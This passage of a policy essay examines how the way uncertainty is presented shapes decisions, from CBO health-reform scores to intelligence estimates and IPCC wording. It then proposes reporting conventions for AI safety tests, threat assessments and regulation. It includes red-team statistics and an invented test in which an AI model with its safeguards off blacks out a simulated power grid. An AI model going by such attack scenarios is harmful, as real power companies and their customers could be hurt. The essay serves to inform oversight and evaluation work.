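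Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this with 400 policymakers, aid officials and researchers recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw invented results with narrow or wide intervals, and then assigned probabilities again. They adjusted to the width of the interval less than the formula requires, but the evidence for this is uneven, since only one of the three main tests was statistically significant. Policymakers were no worse at this than researchers, though they began with firmer beliefs despite knowing less about the programmes.

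Participants also gave too much weight to good news. Vivalt and Coville calculated how the two biases would affect a typical participant who saw six studies of a cash transfer programme. That person would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points when the evidence supported 4.1, and the range of effects they considered plausible would be 31% too narrow.

Intervals did affect how participants allocated money. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of them to divide funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. When the results for cash transfers had wide intervals, participants gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more. Vivalt and Coville estimate, very roughly, that the cut would have been 14.5 points if participants had understood the intervals properly. This is the best evidence from these experiments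 that officials act on a range, and it suggests that they react in the right direction but too weakly.

Reporting the equivalent sample size worked slightly better than reporting a 95% interval. In a follow-up, 877 online workers bid tokens for results of varying precision. Someone following Bayes' rule would have bid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least. Workers bid 22 and 17 when they saw a 95% interval, and 26 and 15 when they saw the equivalent sample size. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that contained the same information.

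The researchers assigned formats at random, so they can attribute the differences to the format. None of these experiments used a statement about AI risk, and none studied officials who had to consider a party, a reputation or a legal duty. The political cases involve all three considerations, which makes it much harder to tell how the format affected decisions.

### A budget score becomes a target

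In 2009 Barack Obama promised to keep the ten-year cost of his health care reform below $900 billion, and Congress relied on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to say whether each version did so. Allen Schick, a budget expert at the Brookings Institution, said in PBS NewsHour's *Cost Estimates Prove Key to Health Reform Debate* (2009) that CBO would ideally give a range, such as $600 billion to $1 trillion, but that "Washington has no stomach for ranges". His example range includes $900 billion, so it would not have shown whether the bill met Obama's limit.

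The New Republic's *We Take Those CBO Numbers Too Seriously* criticised CBO's single figure of $848 billion for one version of the bill. If the true cost had been just over 6% higher, that version would have exceeded the limit. According to the health economist Jon Gabel, CBO had overestimated the cost of an earlier Medicare expansion by nearly 40%. The margin was therefore small compared with the errors CBO could plausibly make, but in public debate the bill was treated as within the limit.

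Legislators also shaped the bill around the score. Schick told PBS NewsHour that members of Congress try out wording on CBO's staff to see how it changes the estimate. Critics at Reason magazine complained that House Democrats had moved an expensive increase in Medicare payments to doctors into a separate bill, and that a Senate version put 99% of the ten-year spending into the last six years. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes a Politico report that Democrats kept quiet about the doctors' payments because Republicans would have used them to argue that the reform did not pay for itself. Jonathan Gruber, an economist who had advised on the reform, later said that it was "written in a tortured way" so that CBO would not count payments under the insurance mandate as taxes. *CBO Won't Hide Biden's Government Takeover of Health Care* (Kerpen, 2020), written by an opponent of such reforms, quotes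 the remark.

In March 2010, CBO sent the Speaker of the House its estimate of a $138 billion cut in deficits. An article on VoxEU points out that the letter expressed no uncertainty. When the Republican Paul Ryan asked CBO to include the doctors' payments, the agency estimated that the bills together would add $59 billion to deficits. A statistical range around the $138 billion would have helped, but it would not have revealed this $197 billion difference, which came from the choice of which bills to count.

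CBO can present such alternatives when it has to. CBO (2010) gave separate estimates of the final amendments for three cases, in which Congress passed the main bill with them, had already enacted it, or rejected it. These showed readers how the answer depended on the fate of the main bill, though they were not low, middle and high estimates.

CBO's score influenced how Democrats wrote the bill, but there is much less evidence that it persuaded any Republicans. In *Partisan Debate Helps Deepen Uncertainty About Fiscal Consequences*, Shaw (2010) reports that Democrats cited CBO's preliminary figures while Republicans dismissed them as tentative. Shortly afterwards, the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, with every Republican voting against it. In *The Budget Uncertainties of Health Reform*, Marron describes analysts still arguing months later over whether the law would save far more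 than CBO expected or greatly increase deficits.

### A president hears several probabilities

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and the invasion failed.

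Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in May 2011, Obama received numerical estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there, but they ranged from about 30% to 90% or more. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. He explained that the analysts had the same information, but those who had spent years successfully tracking terrorists were confident, while those who remembered the mistake over Iraq's weapons were not. Obama summed up the odds as "50–50" in the discussion and as "55/45" in a television interview a few days after the raid.

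Whether the disagreement mattered depends on how sure Obama needed to be. If a successful raid would bring benefit *B* and a raid on the wrong house would do harm *H*, he should go ahead when the probability of success exceeds *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm were half the benefit, the threshold would be one in three. An officer who said 30% would then have reason to advise against the raid, but 50%, 55% and 60% all support it, so Obama's rounding would have changed nothing. If the threshold were 57%, Obama's 50% would rule out a raid that Morell's 60% supported.

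A wide spread of estimates can also be a reason to wait, if more evidence is likely to settle the dispute. Morell's explanation suggests that more evidence might not have settled this one, because the analysts differed more in temperament than in what they knew. Officials also feared that waiting would lead to a leak, and the helicopter crews wanted to fly on the moonless nights at the start of May. Vice President Joe Biden advised Obama to wait, but the CIA's director favoured the raid, and Obama ordered it. The raid succeeded, but a single outcome cannot prove whether his advisers presented the odds well.

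### A headline without its qualifications

On 3 December 2007, the US National Intelligence Council published the main judgments of an estimate on Iran. In the first sentence, the council judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. A footnote defined "programme" as weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. Iran was still enriching uranium, which is generally the hardest part of making a bomb.

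The opening paragraph also stated, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon. It added that the Energy Department and the council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole weapons programme. Yet headlines focused on the halt, and Iran's president claimed a victory. George W. Bush later wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had tied his hands on military action.

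This happened even though the agencies had corrected several faults in their 2002 estimate on Iraq. They had defined their terms, explained their confidence levels and included the dissent in the public text. But readers who stopped after the first sentence missed the footnote that limited its meaning. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council, later explained that analysts had written the judgments for officials who already knew about the declared enrichment. For the public, the agencies could have begun by saying that Iran had stopped designing warheads but was still enriching uranium, which would help it build a bomb later.

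Better wording might not have changed the reaction much. In 2005 the agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, so the finding that it had halted its program was a striking reversal however they worded it. American forces were also fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, which was another reason to avoid a war with Iran. The estimate did not end diplomatic pressure, since the UN Security Council adopted further sanctions on Iran in March 2008.

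### "Low confidence" as a reason to dismiss a finding

American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and Donald Trump announced that night that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Two days later, journalists reported a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessment that the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Officials stressed that it was preliminary and that the DIA had low confidence in it.

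The low-confidence label was accurate, since a first assessment of damage deep underground could hardly justify more confidence. But if the best estimate was a three-month delay, low confidence meant that the true delay might have been two years or one month. The label gave officials no reason to think the damage was greater than the DIA had estimated. Irwin and Mandel's participants made a similar mistake.

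A fuller statement would have been harder to use in this way. For example, the DIA might have written that there was a 60% chance of a delay under six months and a 15% chance of one over two years (these figures are invented). An official could still have rejected those figures but could not have cited them as support for a long delay. The agency's rules may have discouraged such percentages. The DIA had experimented with them in 1976, but Friedman and colleagues quote a 2015 memorandum in which it told analysts that it "does not condone" their use to express likelihood.

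Probably no format would have protected the assessment. Trump had committed himself publicly before analysts could examine the damage, and the leak allowed officials to attack the leaker as well as the finding. On 25 June the CIA's director announced that credible intelligence showed severe damage that would take years to repair. Early in July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Officials who already wanted a different answer could therefore cite a different agency, and they could point to the "low confidence" label as a respectable reason to reject the assessment.

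### Governments bargain over the wording

Governments can contest the wording of each IPCC summary for policymakers before publication. Their delegates approve it sentence by sentence in a meeting with the scientists who wrote it. *Uncertainty* describes the session on the physical science report, held online from 26 July to 6 August 2021.

Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to a sentence that called human influence on the climate "unequivocal". India's delegates argued that confidence and likelihood differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. The authors and Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact. In the compromise, the governments kept the claim's certainty ("unequivocal") but changed what it covered, from the warming of the "climate system" to the warming of "atmosphere, ocean, and land".

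In another exchange, the Saudi delegates wanted to keep the word "main", rather than "dominant", to describe one cause of warming, because "dominant" was not part of the IPCC's defined vocabulary. They also argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely". That argument seems to confuse the share of the warming that the cause explained, which was more than 50%, with the probability that it explained that much, which was "very likely". The published summary kept both "main" and "very likely".

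*Uncertainty* reports that the Saudi delegation often asked for sentences to be deleted if the authors could not quantify or clarify them. These requests slowed the meeting and cast doubt on findings that did not fit a scale. German delegates, by contrast, asked several times why established facts needed a grade. The chapter suggests that authors now use more graded language partly because they expect such challenges. If so, the grades reflect the objections authors expect as well as the evidence.

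Strict definitions can help both sides in this bargaining. A delegate can use them to demand a number that does not exist, while an author can use them to resist a weaker word by citing the evidence that the definition requires. It is hard to tell from one meeting which effect is larger. The approval process also makes it hard for governments to disown a sentence later, because their own delegates accepted it.

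### How the United Nations presented its AI report

The UN's scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a week before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Panel members did not have to endorse every point. The report used words such as "may" and listed seven areas in which it reached no confident conclusions, but the people who presented it were more definite.

| Speaker or outlet | Words | Comparison with the report |
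|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair | The gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Kept the report's wording |
| Maria Ressa, co-chair | "It is the minimum we all agree on" | Claimed more agreement than the report did |
| António Guterres, Secretary-General | "Do not wait" | Added a recommendation that the panel had not made |
| UN News headline | "The science is here" | Omitted the gaps in the evidence |

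Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a United Nations transcript of the launch. She argued that 40 scientists from different backgrounds drift towards the centre and demand the most evidence for the most contested claims. That is plausible, but if members could sign the report without accepting every finding, some findings may go further than some members would. She also said the report was honest about what the panel did not know.

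In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres called the report preliminary and said that the panel would keep working. His advice not to wait is compatible with the uncertainty, because a government can reasonably act on a risk before it knows its size. His statement that "we can no longer say we did not know" is harder to reconcile with the report, in which the panel could not reach confident conclusions on AI's effects on jobs or on whether existing rules work.

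UN News' *‘The science is here’* took its headline from Guterres and left the list of seven uncertain areas out of its summary. It also quoted Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who called the realities in the report "independently verified", although the panel had reviewed existing research rather than run its own tests. UN News is part of the UN, so its coverage is better evidence of how the UN wanted people to receive the report than of how independent newspapers read it.

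At the launch, an Al Jazeera correspondent asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that both Washington and Beijing could use the report because it made no recommendations. The drawback was that Guterres supplied the message that people could repeat, and it contained none of the panel's qualifications.

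### What else could explain the decisions?

The format cannot explain why Congress passed the health reform, since most bills with a CBO score never become law. The Democrats had a president who wanted the reform and majorities in both chambers. The score also mattered procedurally, because the final amendments went through a budget process that required savings. No government has a comparable duty to act on the UN panel's findings. The same Al Jazeera correspondent pointed out that the US government had just taken away two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and reinstated them the night before the launch. Officials did not need the panel's report to make those decisions.

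Political interest explains much of the reaction to the DIA's 2025 assessment, but less of the reaction to the 2007 estimate. The Bush administration published that estimate even though it damaged the administration's own policy, and Bush treated it as a real constraint. One difference is that the agencies issued the 2007 estimate jointly and openly, while the 2025 assessment came from one agency and was leaked. Who issued each assessment and how it became public seem to have mattered more than its confidence level, but two cases 18 years apart differ in too many other ways to prove this.

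A report's timing can make its format seem to have influenced policy when it didn't. The UN published its report on 1 July, a week before a meeting in Geneva that was already scheduled, so a government that announced a new policy there might have prepared it months earlier. To show that the report influenced the policy, a researcher would need evidence such as drafts of the policy from before and after 1 July, or officials' accounts of what changed their minds.

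The experiments suggest that formats have modest effects, such as a shift of less than one point on a seven-point scale. Effects of that size are unlikely to sway committed officials, but they could matter in a close decision. The health reform would have failed if four of its supporters in the House had voted against it. Some wavering Democrats said they cared about the deficit, and a range that included higher deficits might have led them to vote against it. It might equally have made no difference, because party leaders had other ways to persuade them.

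## Which conventions should AI safety institutes and regulators adopt?

Reporting formats seem to have only modest effects on decisions, but institutes and regulators can change them easily. The four kinds of AI document are based on different evidence, so they need different conventions.

### Existing proposals

Some AI safety researchers favour adopting the IPCC's probability terms, preferably with the number in brackets after each one. Climate scientists have tested these terms through decades of public controversy. But the lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities from 0 to 1%, so catastrophe risks of 1 in 200 and 1 in a million would get the same label. Likelihood terms also don't convey the quality of the evidence or any dissent.

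Other proposals concern who writes the assessment. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) recommended two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years with close government involvement, much as the IPCC does, and independent scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. Pouget and colleagues thought political interests were most likely to distort uncertain findings, such as the likelihood of future scenarios, so they assigned forecasting to the independent scientists. The UN instead set up a panel that reports annually and is meant to be independent of governments. That panel is freer to publish probabilities, but governments may feel less bound by them.

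In April 2025, before the UN had settled the panel's design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested that a council of 40 governments approve the experts' annual report. Any government could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. Unlike at the IPCC, a single government could not hold up a sentence, though 14 could block the whole report. The experts would also follow a norm of including every credible position.

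The UN created no such council. Oweke, who represented developing countries in the negotiations, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence. Governments let the panel write its own procedures, so its members could still adopt dissent footnotes. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the preliminary report, urged the panel to show minority positions, explain what counts as consensus and state its confidence in calibrated language.

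The international network of AI institutes has made the most progress on conventions for tests. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree that evaluators should state uncertainties explicitly and make their headline findings clear to policymakers, but not on how flexible report templates should be. The network's July 2026 guidance calls for intervals or standard errors, repeated trials and a record of the settings that evaluators tried and discarded.

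*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological dangers. Under the checklist, developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, whether anyone disagreed with it, and how long staff had to interpret the results before the model's release. The checklist measures how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test could still score well.

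These proposals mostly concern tests or scientific panels. The table extends them to all four kinds of document.

| Document | What each main finding should state | Where the convention comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | Successes and attempts, an interval, the test conditions, and whether the result is a lower bound | Experimental statistics |
| Threat assessment | Likelihood as a word and a number, confidence with reasons, and indicators that would change the judgment | Intelligence agencies |
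| Synthesis report | A grade for the evidence, the extent of agreement, and any dissent with its reasons | The IPCC and, for dissent, American intelligence |
| Regulatory file | A precisely defined event, a range for its probability, and a safety margin | EFSA and toxicology |

### Test reports

Testers should publish the number of successes and attempts, such as "3 of 50", because readers can't calculate an uncertainty interval from a phrase like "occasionally succeeds". In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends intervals for almost all evaluations.

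Testers should also say what a result is a lower bound for, since a lower bound from one simulated network may not hold for real companies.

A result with no failures of safety needs one more figure, the smallest rate of harm that the test could have detected. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate what such a result is worth. Suppose a model produces harmful answers at either a higher rate, *p*₁, or a lower rate, *p*₀. If both rates are small, the number of harmless answers in a row needed to divide the odds of the higher rate by *F* is roughly

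*n* ≈ ln *F* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Testers need about 140 harmless answers to halve the odds that the rate of harmful answers is 1% rather than 0.5%, and about 139,000 to halve the odds that it is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 200,000. An ordinary test can therefore provide useful reassurance about common harms but almost none about very rare ones. Skilled testers who adapt their attacks can learn more from each attempt if their methods succeed much more often against dangerous models than against safe ones.

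Fan charts do not transfer well to test reports. CBO can build one because it forecasts the same quantities every year, while AI testers face new models and often have to replace their tests. Likelihood terms for real harm do not belong in test reports either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises treating test frequencies as calibrated probabilities. If a model answers 2% of dangerous requests in a test, the probability of harm still depends on how many people make such requests and what they do with the answers.

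The main drawback is the extra testing. Concluding that a success rate is below 1% takes 300 straight failures. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $50,000 and take about 4,600 hours, though testers could run many at once. Building another network would probably cost much more, since Zero Energy took five months to build, but testing on it would reveal more about how the model performs elsewhere.

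### Threat assessments

The NCSC already uses defined likelihood terms when it assesses AI. It should print the number beside each term, because this helps readers understand the terms better. It should also state its confidence, and the reasons for it, in a separate sentence. British analysts already have a method for rating confidence, so this would need little new training.

Indicators help officials decide when to revisit a decision. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which results would change the next step. Threat analysts could choose indicators in the same way. "More attackers use AI" is a poor indicator because it will almost certainly happen and would not help a minister decide what to do.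 "An AI model defeats an actively defended replica of the grid" is better because it could trigger spending that the minister had postponed.

The British yardstick's lowest term is too broad for catastrophes, so analysts should add a frequency if they have a basis for one. The BND lab's method of starting from a base rate is hard to apply to an attack that has never happened. Analysts can start from past attacks that didn't involve AI, but they should explain why those cases are comparable.

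Publishing numbers would make an agency's errors more visible. Even a perfectly calibrated agency will have some misses, and opponents will quote them. An agency that publishes its whole record can at least show whether it misses more often than it should.

### Synthesis reports

A panel that summarises research should grade the evidence and agreement behind each main finding, as the IPCC does. AI panels should also state who produced the evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own systems but relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Five studies from one company might agree because its researchers share methods and incentives, so a panel should give them less weight than five independent studies.

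Dissent is useful only if readers can tell what it concerns, so each dissent should identify the disputed finding, how many members reject it, their reason, and their preferred wording. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the first international report, let members of its advisory panel record differing views in footnotes or an appendix. According to Pouget and colleagues, Ireland's representative objected that the general tone of the interim report was "excessively negative". Readers can't tell from this which risk the representative thought was exaggerated, or by how much.

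The IPCC's approval process would not suit AI risk assessments, because IPCC assessments take six to seven years and governments would have to negotiate findings about AI models that had already left the market. A two-thirds vote would be faster, but it is a poor way to settle a probability. If 27 members vote for "likely" and 13 vote against, readers cannot tell whether the minority thought the chance was 60% or 6%. A panel should instead collect each member's estimate privately and publish the median and the spread.

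This also means departing from the IPCC's rule that reserves probabilities for high-confidence findings. Under that rule, an AI panel would omit probabilities for most of the worst risks, the ones ministers most need to compare. The panel can instead publish a wide probability range and label the evidence as weak.

Grading takes time from unpaid or busy experts, and dissents give interested parties something to quote. Oweke notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. Their expertise is valuable, but readers should see a dissenter's interests beside the dissent. Otherwise, one company's objection could look like a split among independent scientists.

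### Regulatory files

A company should define the event clearly enough that someone could later tell whether it happened, as EFSA's experts do with their questions. "Serious cyber misuse" is too vague. The company could instead write "Within a year of release, someone uses our model in a single attack that causes more than €100 million in damage," but it would also need to explain how it would decide whether the model had contributed. It should then give a range for the probability and explain how it arrived at that range.

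Regulators should require a safety margin that allows for chance variation. Suppose a company says it needs stronger safeguards when a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. With a twofold margin, the company could go without those safeguards only if the upper end of the 95% interval were below 10%. In a test of 50 attempts, the model would have to fail every time, because even one success gives an upper end of about 10.5%. In a test of 200 attempts, the model could succeed up to 11 times and still meet the requirement.

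A model with a true success rate of 5% would pass the shorter test about 8% of the time and the longer one about 70% of the time. The rule therefore gives companies with safer models a reason to run longer tests. It also gives companies a reason to repeat a test until they pass, so they should file their test plans with the regulator beforehand and report every run.

AI regulators can't simply adopt toxicologists' safety factor of 100, because they have no comparable convention for how much a model's score rises when users find better tools or get around its safeguards. Any factor they set would at first be partly a policy choice. The AI Office could improve the factor by comparing models' scores at release with their scores six months later.

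Companies would spend more on testing and might fear that regulators or courts would use the numbers against them. The AI Office would need staff who can check the estimates. For loss of control, the Office should accept "we cannot estimate this" if the company explains why and describes its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues' checklist would also fill a gap in the EU code, because it includes a description of notable disagreements about how to interpret a company's results.

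### One finding in four formats

Suppose an institute tests an AI model on a simulated power company. The testers have switched off the model's safeguards, and nobody defends the network. The model shuts down the simulated power supply in 3 of 50 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 16%. A minister asks whether the government should pay for better defences at real power companies.

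To answer that, the institute's assessors have to combine the test result with their own judgments of how often attackers will try, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. In this invented case, they assume 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and £60 million in damage from each blackout. They chose 1%, a sixth of the success rate in the test, because real companies have defenders.

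A budget office might write, "AI-enabled attacks on the power supply will cost about £12 million a year. This estimate is uncertain because little information exists on attempted attacks." The office gets this figure by multiplying 20 attempted attacks a year by a 1% chance that each causes a blackout and a cost of £60 million per blackout. A minister can compare the figure with the cost of the defences, but cannot tell from it that about four years in five would pass without a blackout.

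An intelligence agency might write: "An AI-enabled attack is unlikely to black out a British region in 2027 or 2028. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one test and limited reporting on attackers' plans." If attackers make 40 attempts over the two years, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one blackout is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. "Unlikely" is the correct British term for that probability, but it may encourage the minister to dismiss a one in three chance.

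A scientific panel might write: "An AI model has shut down a simulated power network without human help. Similar models could cause blackouts in real networks (limited evidence, medium agreement, low confidence)." The first sentence needs no grade because it reports a fact. The grade in the second describes the state of knowledge well but doesn't give the minister a probability of blackouts.

The combined format below keeps the most useful parts of each.

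| Part | Draft text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "The model shut down the simulated power supply in 3 of 50 attempts. Its safeguards were off, and nobody defended the network." | Observation |
| Interval | "The 95% interval for its success rate under these conditions is 2% to 16%, assuming independent attempts." | Calculation |
| Limits | "Better tools would probably raise this rate, and active defenders would probably lower it. We measured neither effect." | Judgment |
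| Likelihood | "There is about a 30% chance ('unlikely' on the British yardstick) that an AI-enabled attack will black out a British region in 2027 or 2028, if defences stay as they are." | Judgment |
| Cost | "The expected damage is about £12 million a year, but most years would have none." | Judgment |
| Confidence | "Low, because we tested one network and know little about attackers' plans. Our eight assessors' estimates run from 10% to 50%." | Judgment |
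| Dissent | "Two assessors put the chance at 10%, because they expect power companies to stop most intruders before they reach the control systems." | Judgment |
| Indicators | "We would raise our estimate if a model succeeded against a defended replica of the grid." | Judgment |
| Review | "We will review this finding by 30 April 2027." | Commitment |

Only the first two rows come from evidence in the test. Another laboratory could check the count and the interval by repeating the test, but it could not confirm the 30% that way, because that figure depends mainly on the assumption that real attacks succeed a sixth as often as simulated ones. The chance of a blackout within two years would be about 92% if real attacks succeeded as often as simulated ones, and about 10% if they succeeded in only 0.25% of attempts. The institute would therefore learn more from repeating the test with defenders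 than from running another 50 attempts without them.

The full format is too long for a minister who will read only one sentence, so the institute should write a headline itself, such as "There is about a 30% chance of an AI-enabled blackout in the next two years, but we have tested only one simulated network." Otherwise, a press officer might take the first row and announce that AI can shut down the grid.

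### Would common formats do more harm than good?

One worry is that these conventions would delay reports. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue in the United Nations University brief *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that AI needs faster reporting than traditional scientific panels provide. But grading findings is a small part of the IPCC's long cycle, which includes extensive review and government approval. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting template is only three pages long. In an emergency, such as the discovery of weaknesses in cryptography, officials could publish just a description of the event, a rough likelihood, their confidence and the date of the next update.

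The UN panel also plans to publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. Oweke writes that these will receive less scientific scrutiny. A brief could carry a provisional grade, which the panel would confirm or change in the next full report.

False precision is harder to avoid. An institute can replace 33% with "about 30%" or a range, and Wilson and colleagues would have it grade the knowledge behind the range. A number is worth printing if it rules out something a reasonable minister might otherwise believe. If every severe risk gets a range of 1% to 40%, the numbers don't help a minister choose between them, and the institute should instead spend its effort on explaining how each harm could happen and what could prevent it.

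Politicians can use a low confidence grade to dismiss a finding, as American officials did with the leaked assessment of the strikes on Iran. Assessors can make this harder by giving the range and stating that the true value could be higher or lower than the estimate. Panels could also adopt a rule against deleting a finding about severe harm solely because confidence in it is low. These measures would not stop a politician who has already decided to dismiss a finding, but they would help journalists and opponents expose the misreading.

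Testers can legitimately keep parts of a test secret. The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the problem. Testers can keep dangerous questions from the public but still explain how they wrote and checked them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. This works only if the public trusts that body, so the statement should disclose any financial or working relationship it has with the developer. Sometimes publishing the likelihood itself would help attackers, and officials should then give it only to the people who need to act on it.

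Companies may also learn to satisfy a template without making their models safer. ISED's post warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Regulators can reduce this danger by specifying what a report must contain while letting companies choose their tests and add other evidence. Regulators would still need to check some results themselves.

### Review dates, track records and signatures

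The definitions of the terms on a scale for AI need not go out of date within months, as some people worry they would, since a 70% chance means the same in 2030 as in 2026. Findings do go out of date. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling at the pace the United Nations panel reports, the figure in one annual report would be too low by a factor of three to eight by the time the next appeared.

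Each finding should therefore have its own review date. An institute should review a finding about task length after about four months if one doubling of that length would change its advice. A finding about how power companies respond to intruders might last for years. The institute should also review a finding early if one of its indicators occurs, and keep the old version online so that readers can see what changed.

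Institutes should publish an annual review of their forecasts, as CBO does, but a single institute may make too few forecasts to learn much from them. If it gives 20 independent events a 30% chance each, about 6 should happen, but anything from 2 to 10 would be unsurprising. If the network's ten members pooled 200 such forecasts, about 60 events should happen, and a total below 47 or above 73 would suggest a problem. Pooling would require members to define events and likelihoods in the same way, which is a good reason to adopt common standards. Many of the pooled forecasts would concern the same few models, however, so they would be less informative than 200 independent ones.

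Warnings can also prevent the events they describe. If the minister pays for better defences and no blackout follows, the 30% forecast was not necessarily too high. CBO deals with a similar problem by adjusting its projections for later laws before measuring most of its errors. The draft finding therefore includes the condition "if defences stay as they are", and reviewers would have to set the forecast aside if the government had changed the defences.

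Someone should sign each judgment. Under the British government's 2024 rules, the chair of the international report had the final say on its content, including the wording. This avoids text that nobody will defend, but it gives one person a lot of influence, so the report should record dissent alongside the chair's signature. In a test report, the head of testing could sign the results and a senior assessor could sign conclusions about the real world. In a regulatory file, a company executive should sign the estimate, and the regulator should sign a separate statement of whether it agrees.

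The minister should sign the regulatory decision but not the risk assessment behind it. Velasco and colleagues argue that keeping assessment separate from regulation protects scientific credibility. They cite the UN's committee on radiation, which has estimated risks since 1955 but leaves safety standards to other bodies. The EU's AI Office cannot separate the two roles completely, because it has to judge companies' risk estimates to enforce the law. It could still have its technical staff record their probability estimate before its lawyers decide whether to act.
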